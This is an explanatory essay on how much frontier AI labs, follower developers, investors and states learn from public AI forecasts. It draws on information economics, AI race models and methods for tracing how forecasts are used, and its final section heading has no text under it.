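# Who Learns from Public AI Forecasts: Frontier Laboratories, Followers, Investors and States

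## Public AI forecasts, their readers and what counts as learning

A public AI forecast is any openly published timeline, compute trend, scaling analysis or capability measurement that people use to judge where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. Nonprofit research groups, academics, forecasting websites and AI companies produce these forecasts, and most are free to read. Their readers include engineers at the companies that train the strongest models, developers elsewhere who are trying to catch up, fund managers, and officials of governments that may be rivals. These readers can all see a forecast at the same time, but they learn different amounts from it because they already knew different things.

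### Four kinds of publication

A timeline is a dated or probabilistic forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. Academics produce timelines by surveying AI researchers, platforms such as Metaculus pool the forecasts of many users, and small groups write scenarios, such as the widely discussed *AI 2027*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the economy put the machines to work, was 2116. A reader who remembers only that "experts expect it by 2047" could easily mistake that date for the forecast of full automation, which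 is 69 years later.

Compute trends record the chips, data centres and training compute that go into AI. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Much of the work on compute trends comes from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. In a report on its own impact, Epoch AI (2026) describes how it tracks construction of the largest data centres through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report that uses a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia to examine China's compute gap.

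Scaling analyses estimate how performance changes when developers add more of these inputs. Many use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. For *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of compute, electric power and training data to the end of the decade and looked for shortages that might stop it. It judged that each bottleneck could probably be overcome, then projected performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Laboratories occasionally release data for such work. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI showed how its pretraining perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) had improved over time, and called on others to do the same.

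Capability measurements describe what existing models can do. The best known is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Epoch AI publishes a rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores per model into one number. Developers also publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with their models.

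These kinds of work draw on one another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, told Epoch AI that his team had used the Capabilities Index to set the recent rate of software progress in a forthcoming timelines model. Readers who follow the index therefore already have some of the information in the timeline, and they count the same evidence twice if they treat the two as independent.

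### Four audiences

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the best capability then available, hold the results of their own training runs, unreleased models, and records of how their staff use them. This private evidence can differ sharply from public evidence. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal research tasks with extrapolations from public benchmarks. By his calculation, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while converting public Capabilities Index scores to METR's scale gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. The 16-minute figure also includes an upward adjustment by Naam.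 Still, OpenAI's series began in January 2026 and was not public until September, so staff could have known for months that the internal results were very different from the public estimates. They do not have the same information about other companies.

A follower is a developer behind the frontier, including a new entrant, that may catch up by using published results. It has some training runs of its own but less compute for failed experiments, and a good publication can spare it some of those failures. How much this helps depends on what holds the follower back, since a publication cannot supply chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute over China at around tenfold and the resulting lead in models at about seven months. It also reports that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, named chip export bans as his company's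 problem in 2024.

Investors read company accounts, talk to executives and employ analysts, but they seldom see a training run. Some pay forecasters to help fill this gap. Epoch AI lists the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and the investment manager Bridgewater Associates among its consultation clients in 2025. Such clients may get much more than the free page offers, so an investor's knowledge of a forecaster's work is weak evidence of what they learned from the public version.

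States have intelligence services and legal powers over the companies on their soil. Many have few officials who can read a technical paper closely, though Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate AI systems themselves. A state's access also depends on where the laboratory is. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House was scrambling to gain access to Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. A foreign government has much less leverage over an American laboratory, so without spying it presumably relies more on published work.

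### Marginal information

Marginal information is what a publication adds to what a reader already knew. Estimating it requires knowing the reader's belief before and after reading, and having some reason to think the reader would not have learned the same thing from another source anyway. Even a long and careful report may provide no marginal information to one reader and a great deal to another.

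A METR study of November 2026 shows that how much readers learn from a publication depends on what they already believed. METR had examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research, and the heavily redacted public version gave a factor of about two. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he made only minor updates. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a factor of at least 1.5, and people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same in public. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The estimates may not measure exactly the same quantity, but the study offered more to a reader who had expected 1.2 than to one who had expected 1.5. Anthropic's staff had the least to learn from the headline figure, and the company also knew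 what had been redacted.

Timing matters as much as content. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that the information from a job at a frontier laboratory would be worth as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is a well-connected outsider who hears a good deal of gossip, so the delay must be longer for a pension fund or a ministry. A measurement that appears after a laboratory has tested its own model adds nothing to what the laboratory knows about that model. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), rests on evaluations of public models, and laboratories have stronger ones in-house.

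It would be too quick to conclude that marginal information simply falls as prior knowledge rises. A well-informed reader can gain from a method even when every fact is old. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that his colleagues use its "Rosetta Stone" approach, a way of translating between scores on different sets of benchmarks, to understand the company's internal models. The scores were DeepMind's already, and the means of comparing them was new. (The example is less clean than it looks, because DeepMind commissioned that work and co-wrote it. It learned from research it had paid for.)

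An ill-informed reader, meanwhile, may be unable to use a public forecast. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast does not show how their decisions would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether a given policy would lower it to 10 percent or raise it to 30. Sarma and colleagues also point out that two people who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different aims and constraints. If two readers act differently, that is therefore only weak evidence that they learned different things.

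### Attention, common knowledge and justification

Publications have effects that involve little or no learning about AI, and it is easy to credit these to information.

The simplest effect is attention. A striking chart can make people look at a subject they had ignored. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark (quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*). Some of those people surely went on to learn a lot, but most of what they learned was available elsewhere, and the chart prompted them to look for it.

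Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose that every large fund privately expects AI spending to keep rising. If a newspaper then prints a graph forecasting this on its front page, fund managers learn nothing new about AI, but each can now assume that the others have seen the graph and may trade accordingly. Such publicity can also change how rivals behave. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models an AI race in which competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart, and may cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close.

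People can also cite a publication to justify a decision they have already made. If a ministry approves a data centre in March and then looks for a compute trend to cite in its April press release, the trend did not inform the approval. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects something similar of *AI 2027*. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he calls such work practically marketing material for companies that need to raise enormous sums. This is his judgement, and he documents no investor who used the scenario that way. Learning can also be missed, because it often leads to no decision. Carol Weiss, a scholar of how governments use research, wrote in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems," a line cited by the education specialist Carrie Conaway.

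Readers can circulate a chart widely without learning much from it, as one point on METR's chart shows. Researchers and Wall Street investors studied the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tailing off, or, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, for confirmation of what they already believed. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 looked like acceleration because it was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months before. A reader who expected no acceleration, only the doubling every four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the original plot, would have predicted about eight and a half hours. METR's confidence interval, as Lee reports, ran from 5 to 66 hours, which included both that prediction and GPT-5.2's six hours. The estimate was therefore almost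 no evidence on whether progress had sped up, and METR's own staff urged readers not to rely on it. An analyst who already believed in acceleration could have used the chart to persuade others without learning anything from it.

### The claims in dispute

The main claim examined here is that the best-informed readers learn the least from public AI forecasts. On this view, frontier laboratories already have better evidence, so they learn little from a public forecast, while followers, investors and foreign governments learn more. If this is right, a group that publishes forecasts to help the world prepare may also be helping others catch up with the leaders and drawing investment into the industry.

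Some critics doubt that anyone learns much from public AI forecasts. Witkin argues that readers learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and that it lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". His criticism concerns one benchmark, but Sarma and colleagues give the doubt some wider support. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. However, they also find real predictive signal in compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all such forecasts are uninformative. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, some readers of the charts moved their beliefs in the wrong direction, which is worse than learning nothing.

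Another rival claim is that laboratories gain most because they can act on what they learn. A laboratory can build a useful fact into its next training run, whereas a follower may understand the fact but lack the chips to use it. This conflicts only partly with the main claim, which is about how far a reader's beliefs move, not how much that movement is worth, so a laboratory could learn the least and still gain the most. The remaining disagreement is about how much laboratories still have to learn. If an insider is only 2.5 months ahead, as Shlegeris guesses, and knows little about rival companies, public evidence about those rivals could be worth a lot even to the best-informed readers.

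The last claim is that public forecasts mainly attract attention, whatever their readers knew before. The Indian Express article says it may be only a slight exaggeration to claim that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market. On this view, ranking audiences by what they learned misses most of what a publication does. Counts of readers and citations cannot show whether this view is right. Epoch AI reports 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025 and 987,000 active users of its website, but those totals would be the same whether the users had learned a great deal or had only looked.

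## What the economics of information says about unequal readers

Economists value a signal by how much it improves the decisions a person makes after seeing it. This makes it possible to measure the value of additional information, and the results only partly support the claim that the best-informed readers gain least.

### The value of a signal

Suppose a reader must choose the year in which to open a data centre. The right year depends on when demand for AI will outgrow the existing supply of chips, which nobody knows. If the loss from a mistake grows with the square of the error, which economists call quadratic loss, then opening two years off is four times as bad as opening one year off. The reader's best choice is then the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities, and the expected loss equals the variance (the average squared error) of that estimate.

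It is easier to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let h be the precision of what the reader already knows and p the precision of a public forecast. If both follow bell curves and their errors are unrelated, the precisions add up. The reader's expected loss then falls from 1/h to 1/(h + p), and the difference is the value of the forecast:

gain = 1/h − 1/(h + p)

Take a forecast with p = 4 and three readers with invented precisions.

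| Reader | Own precision h | Loss before reading | Loss after reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Follower | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Investor | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For any given p the gain falls as h rises, so the ranking does not depend on these numbers. But it reflects only how much each reader's error shrinks, and some readers lose more than others from the same error. If the laboratory's stake in its decision is 100 times the investor's, the laboratory gains more, 1.25 in the investor's units against 0.8 for the investor. The two gains are equal when the laboratory's stake is 64 times the investor's.

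### Blurred copies and news about rivals

The formula holds only if the forecast's errors are unrelated to the reader's own. The statistician David Blackwell studied the opposite case, in which one signal is a blurred version of another, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). A signal is a blurred version of a sharper one if someone with the sharper signal could produce it by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell proved that a person with the sharper signal can do at least as well in every decision as a person with the blurred one. He also proved the converse, that a signal that lets its holder do at least as well in every decision must be the sharper one in this sense. A reader who already has the sharper signal therefore gains nothing from the blurred one.

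Suppose a laboratory tests its own model on 1,000 tasks and a newspaper prints the success rate rounded to the nearest ten percent. The laboratory gains nothing from the newspaper's figure, however precise that figure may be for everyone else. If an outside group tests the same model on different tasks, its result will contain its own errors instead of being a blurred copy of the laboratory's result. The laboratory's gain is then small but positive, like the 0.0125 in the table.

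Blackwell's result does not apply to data on rivals, because a laboratory's own training logs do not contain a more precise version of that data. Precision always refers to a particular question, and a laboratory may have a precision of 16 about its own models but only 1 about a competitor's next one. On the competitor's model it is in the investor's position, with a gain of 0.8, and if its stake is 100 times the investor's, the forecast is worth 80. Things a laboratory cannot test, such as how quickly a competitor is building data centres, are better examples than a rival's released model, which any laboratory can pay to access and test.

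### Private gain and public prices

In the cases so far, one reader's gain has not harmed anyone else. In markets it often does, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Someone who learns early that a share price will rise can buy from people who do not know this, and gains what they lose. If the knowledge does not change what anyone produces, society is no richer, and whatever the buyer spent on finding out first is wasted. A fund manager who reads a compute forecast an hour before the rest of the market and buys shares in a chip maker may earn a great deal without increasing the supply of chips.

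Hirshleifer also found that early public information can do harm by preventing people from insuring each other. Suppose one company earns 100 if demand for AI booms and nothing if it stalls, another earns the reverse, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If both dislike risk, they will agree to share their earnings, and each will have 50 whatever happens. But if a perfectly reliable forecast appears before they sign, the company that knows it will earn 100 has no reason to share, and the other gets nothing. If each company values money by its square root, sharing is worth about 7.1 to it and the gamble is worth 5, so both would have voted beforehand against publishing the forecast. This result depends on the example having no production. A real forecast may also help companies build the right number of data centres, and this benefit can outweigh the lost insurance.

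Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices cannot make private research redundant. In their model, traders can pay for research on an asset's return or rely on its price alone. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would reveal nothing, and research would become profitable again. The market can therefore settle only when prices reveal some of the information, leaving informed traders an advantage just large enough to cover what they paid. The argument requires that research cost money and that some random trading make it harder to infer from the price what informed traders know.

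A free forecast takes little effort to read, so it should give an investor little advantage over other investors once they have all read it, even if it improved everyone's beliefs a lot. The investor in the table cut an expected loss from 1 to 0.2, which is valuable for deciding how much to save or whether to build a factory, but may be worth close to nothing for beating the market. This is presumably part of why investment firms pay Epoch AI for consultations when so much of its work is free.

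Free forecasts also replace research that readers would otherwise have bought. Suppose the investor with h = 1 can commission a private study with a precision of 4 at a cost of 0.1. Without a public forecast, the study is worth 0.8 and the investor buys it. With the forecast, the investor already has a precision of 5, so the study would be worth only 0.09 and the investor does not buy it. The investor ends up with a precision of 5 either way, so the forecast saves 0.1 in research costs but adds nothing to what the investor knows. Comparing the investor's beliefs before and after reading the forecast would still show a large change.

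### When readers care what other readers think

People who read a forecast often want to know what others will make of it, as well as whether it is right. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model around this wish. A large population of people each choose an action, and each wants it to be close to an unknown quantity θ and also close to what everyone else does. Their best action follows the rule

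action = (1 − r) × (my estimate of θ) + r × (my estimate of the average action)

where r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match the others. Everyone sees one public signal with precision p, and each person also sees a private signal with precision h.

Someone who cared only about θ would give the public signal a weight of p/(p + h). In this population people give it more, for the following reason. Suppose everyone gives it a weight of w. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average action is w times the public signal plus (1 − w) times θ. The public signal therefore helps a person to predict the others' behaviour twice over, because it is evidence about θ and because the others are using it. Putting this average into the action rule and solving for the weight that is consistent with itself gives

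w = p / (p + h(1 − r))

With h = 16, p = 4 and r = 0.75, everyone gives the public signal a weight of 0.5, even though they know it is much weaker evidence than their private signal. A person who wanted only to be right would give it a weight of 0.2.

This can hurt because an error in the public signal moves everybody in the same direction. Morris and Shin judge welfare by how close actions are to θ, since in their model whatever one person gains by matching the crowd someone else loses. Society's expected loss is then

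(p + h(1 − r)²) / (p + h(1 − r))²

and a slightly more precise public signal makes this loss larger whenever p is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)h. That can happen only if r is above one half. In the example, the threshold is p = 2. Without any public signal the loss is 0.0625. It rises to 0.083 at p = 2, then falls again, and gets back to 0.0625 only at p = 8. A public signal with p = 4 therefore leaves this society worse off than silence would. If people have no private information, on the other hand, more public information always helps.

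Many people took this as an argument against openness, particularly for central banks. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information* and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, argued that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The quantity (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never larger than one eighth, so a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if that signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private one. Svensson thought this very unlikely. He also showed that if the two signals are equally precise, welfare is always higher with the public signal than without it. In the example, the loss falls to 0.0425 at p = 16.

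This reply looks convincing for most readers of AI forecasts. Investors probably have the strongest wish to match each other, since a share is worth what others will pay for it, but their private evidence is poor, so they are far from the conditions under which a better forecast does harm. Laboratories have good private evidence but much less reason to match others. The concern about shared errors still applies to investors in a weaker form. With h = 1, p = 4 and r = 0.75, they give the public forecast a weight of 0.94, where 0.8 would be best for accuracy, and if the forecast is wrong, they are all wrong together.

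Angeletos and Pavan (2007) generalise the point in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. When people want to match each other, they respond more strongly to public information, and total activity swings more widely. Private information matters more to people who want to act differently from others. A follower looking for a neglected research direction may be in the second situation, which would give it a reason to discount a chart that every competitor has seen.

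### Races

Competitors can respond to information by acting sooner. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models two firms or research teams deciding when to invest in a project that may be worthless. Each receives its own stream of evidence, which can contain only bad news, so its confidence grows as long as none arrives. Only the first to invest earns anything, and only if the project is good. When failures are public, each team benefits from both streams of evidence but also invests earlier. When failures are private, each team worries that its rival has held back because of bad news, so it waits for more evidence of its own.

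In both cases the fear of being second drives the teams to invest as soon as the expected profit reaches zero, so they gain nothing from sharing their failures. An outsider who minds wasted investment more than the teams do would prefer them to keep their failures private. This result depends on the winner taking everything. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that making failures public can be better once the runner-up also earns enough. For AI developers, this means that publishing an account of a failed training method might save followers a lot of wasted effort if the market has room for several of them, but much of that benefit would disappear in a race with a single prize.

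*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concerns information about the competitors themselves. It models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

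Armstrong and colleagues solve the race under three conditions of knowledge:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(en), or full safety when that figure is above 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong teams can afford to be careful.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

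The last formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most careful the leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A smaller lead Δ lowers this limit.

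For two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster in two different races.

| What the teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both races are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the first race, where capability counts for a lot and enmity is at its maximum, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. A winner that knows only its own capability takes a large risk only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes a large risk if the runner-up is close, which happens more often. In the second race, where enmity is lower and capability counts for less, making capabilities public instead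 of private lowers the risk.

These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so a team can know exactly how much safety it must give up. The condition of total ignorance also describes today's laboratories poorly, because they have records of their own training runs. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the truth, because researchers did not know how hard AI was or which route would lead there. The relevant comparison now is between the second and third rows of the table, and its direction varies.

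In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states choose between safety and performance much as Armstrong's teams do, but a lead in performance improves a state's chances without guaranteeing a win. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. Low decisiveness describes a technology that still needs a lucky discovery. High decisiveness describes one that everybody knows how to build, where the best-resourced state will probably finish first. The paper is the published version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so the two are not independent evidence.

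Emery-Xu and colleagues compare unknown, private and public capabilities, and find that unknown capabilities are never more dangerous than private ones. Making capabilities public calms rivals who are far apart but leads close rivals to cut corners on safety. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high, so public information is then riskier than private information. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger and public information is safer. In one simulation, the ranking of public and private information changes at m = 6.

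The explanation is that, among close rivals, a fall in decisiveness quickly reduces the reward for cutting corners. The space race fits the pattern. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to hurry its own satellite programme, which reached orbit four months later. These historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues already had the model when they chose them and cannot measure m for any of them.

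It is hard to say whether decisiveness is high in AI. If progress comes mainly from adding training compute according to a known scaling law, then it is high, and a chart showing two laboratories level with each other is dangerous. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, the same chart may do no harm. Knowledge of capabilities may also affect agreements less than it affects races. Bova and colleagues extend Armstrong's model by having every firm promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less bad. They find that firms would rarely want to break the promise after learning one another's capabilities.

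### Delay in seeing a rival stop

In the race models above, each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race that unfolds over time. Each of two firms advances its technology at a constant speed until it chooses to stop, and it cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if the other does. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said something similar about a pause.

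If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race does not go past a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm would not want to go on even if its rival's technology stayed the same. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, and remains exposed to the disaster, until the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by stopping alone. When news is fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, and under some further conditions on profits and risk the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay. In their main numerical example, the dividing line between slow and fast news is an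 average delay of 15 units of time. That example has a very high risk of disaster, and lowering the risk from 1 to 0.6 per unit of time in their formula reduces the dividing line to 7. Less dangerous technologies need faster news to ensure that the race ends, because the firms have less to fear from carrying on.

Faster news can also make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh add uncertainty about whether a rival is reasonable or will never stop. Both firms can end the race by stopping at an agreed moment, but fast news weakens this arrangement because each firm can wait a little, at little loss, to check that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow, which fast news makes easier. With odds of 0.09 that the rival is reasonable (a probability of about 8%), the agreed stop no longer works once the average news delay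 falls below 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under about 0.6. Between these two values, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a stop is permanent and that any news of it is conclusive. Public forecasts rarely provide conclusive news. A new benchmark score shows that a laboratory was still advancing some months ago, and a lack of new scores may mean that it has stopped or that it is keeping a stronger model private.

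Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, deal with hidden models more directly. Firms can slow down and speed up again, and risk arises when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of progress in safety. Firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety does, and threaten a full race if anyone cheats. But if rivals see a model only when it is deployed, a firm that cheats can race in secret until then. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and deployment takes six months, the cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. At low risk the agreement fails whatever the delay. At intermediate risk it holds only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can hold with any delay because no firm wants to race. At intermediate risk, then, a published measurement of internal models could be worth much more to a frontier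 laboratory than a measurement of released ones.

### What the models leave out

In these models, every reader can act on what it learns, but real readers often cannot. Suppose a follower has only enough chips to move a quarter of the way from its present plan to the plan it would choose after reading a forecast. Under quadratic loss it still gets 44% of the full gain, or about 0.055 of the 0.125 in the first example, because the first steps towards a better plan add the most. A follower that cannot move at all gains nothing, and nor does a ministry without the budget or legal power to act, however much its officials learn. An investor can usually sell a share in seconds, so the gap between investors and followers is wider than the difference in their precisions alone would make it.

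The models also assume that readers know how precise the public signal is. A reader of an AI forecast has to guess its precision and consider whether the source has an interest in the answer. Suppose the investor thinks that a forecast with p = 4 may be slanted, in an unknown direction and with a variance of 1. The forecast's usable precision falls to 0.8, and its value to the investor falls from 0.8 to 0.44. A reader who trusts the source more will get more from the same forecast. Distrust can also lead to the opposite of what a source intended. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would accept that it had lost the race. The United States had no public proof either way, believed it was behind and built faster. In 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union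 had four.

Trusting a forecast too much can also leave a reader worse off than not reading it. The gain in the formula is never negative because the formula assumes that the reader gives the forecast the correct weight. An investor who gives a forecast a weight of 0.8, as if its precision were 4, when its true precision is only 0.5, has an expected loss of 1.32, compared with 1 without the forecast. If Naam's criticism is right, some readers of public benchmarks may be in this position.

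Finally, the models treat the unknown quantity as fixed, but a forecast of AI progress can change the progress it describes. An early timeline may attract investment and bring the date forward, or frighten a government into restrictions that push it back. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster knows how people will react and allows for it. Suppose that AI would reach some capability in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and that investors expect it in 2045. For each year that a published forecast is earlier than investors expected, extra spending brings the real date forward by half a year. A forecaster who publishes 2040 will be wrong, because the capability will arrive in the middle of 2037. A forecast of 2035 will come true, because it is ten years earlier than investors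 expected and so brings the date forward five years from 2040.

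## How the use of a forecast can be traced

Outsiders can rarely tell what a reader believed before and after reading a forecast, but they can look for traces of its use. A trace might be a footnote in a ministry's plan, a chart in an investor's presentation, or a share price that jumps on the day of release. Some of these traces are much stronger evidence of use than others.

### Three grades of evidence

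Suppose an energy ministry has to decide how much grid capacity to reserve for data centres, and a research group forecasts that AI's power demand will double every year. If the introduction to the ministry's plan cites the forecast, that is a mention, the weakest grade of evidence that the forecast was used. The plan itself is enough to prove a mention, but a mention shows only that somebody at the ministry had heard of the forecast, or had copied the reference from somebody who had.

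Use in an argument or calculation is stronger evidence, because a conclusion depends on the publication. A spreadsheet or methods appendix can show this. If the ministry's spreadsheet cites the forecast as the source for an annual growth figure of 2, changing the 2 to 1.5 will lower the recommended capacity. The officials may still have learned nothing from the forecast, because they might have used 2 anyway and wanted a respectable source for it.

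The strongest grade is a changed decision, meaning that the reader did something it would not have done without the publication. No single document can prove this, because the claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. An investigator needs at least a dated plan from before the publication, another from after it, and some reason to rule out other causes of the difference.

Readers do not have to pass through these grades in order. A hedge fund may sell shares because of a forecast and never mention it, while a minister may quote the same forecast in ten speeches and change nothing. The number of mentions is therefore not a reliable guide to the number of decisions.

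### Counting mentions

Scholarly citations are the easiest mentions to count, but investors and officials write few papers. Researchers also cite work they have barely used. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 physics papers and judged about 40% of them perfunctory.

Many authors also copy references from each other. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury's *Read Before You Cite!* (2003) found that 196 of about 4,300 citations to one famous physics paper contained a misprint, but that there were only 45 different misprints. Authors who had each worked from the original would have made different mistakes, so Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred that most had copied the reference from another paper's list and that only about a fifth had read the original. That estimate is probably too low, since people can copy a reference and still read the paper.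 The same method could work for AI forecasts. If twenty government reports repeat the same wrong figure for a model's training compute, probably only one of the writers read the original forecast.

Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and records the research each one cites. It covers only public documents, and it classes a think tank's pamphlet as a policy document, just as it does a ministry's white paper. Its matching works best for journal articles with standard identifiers. Many AI forecasts are web pages or interactive charts, so it probably misses many citations to them.

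Lists of mentions also mix different grades of use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps one for its AI policy website, *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions*. One entry is a March 2026 speech in which Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, used the OECD's index of national AI policies as data. That is use in an argument, but a count of mentions would give it the same weight as a passing compliment.

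Searches of company filings, earnings calls and investor presentations can help trace how investors use forecasts. But lawyers write the risk warnings in filings, and managers choose charts for presentations to persuade. A chip maker raising capital, for example, has a reason to prefer the steepest forecast available. Funds disclose even less. Large investment managers in the United States must list their holdings of American shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but need not give reasons.

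Counts of media mentions mostly measure attention, whether the mentions appear in American newspapers or in Chinese articles about Western essays. If fifty newspapers reprint one news agency story, the count can rise by fifty.

### Asking readers and watching prices

Interviews and surveys can uncover uses that left no written record. But officials may wish to seem well informed, and those who found a forecast useful are probably more willing to talk about it. Memory also distorts the answers. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. An official who now thinks AI is moving quickly may sincerely remember always having thought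 so, and so underreport what a forecast taught them.

Event studies use prices, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. Suppose a chip maker's shares usually move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. On the day a forecast comes out, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 4%, so 2.5 percentage points are unexplained. If the unexplained part typically varies by about two percentage points on ordinary days, a gap at least this large in either direction turns up about one day in five, so the forecast may not have caused it. A longer window includes investors who read the forecast late, but also more unrelated news. Even a clear jump does not show what investors learned, since they may have bought only because they expected others to.

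### What publishers report about their own impact

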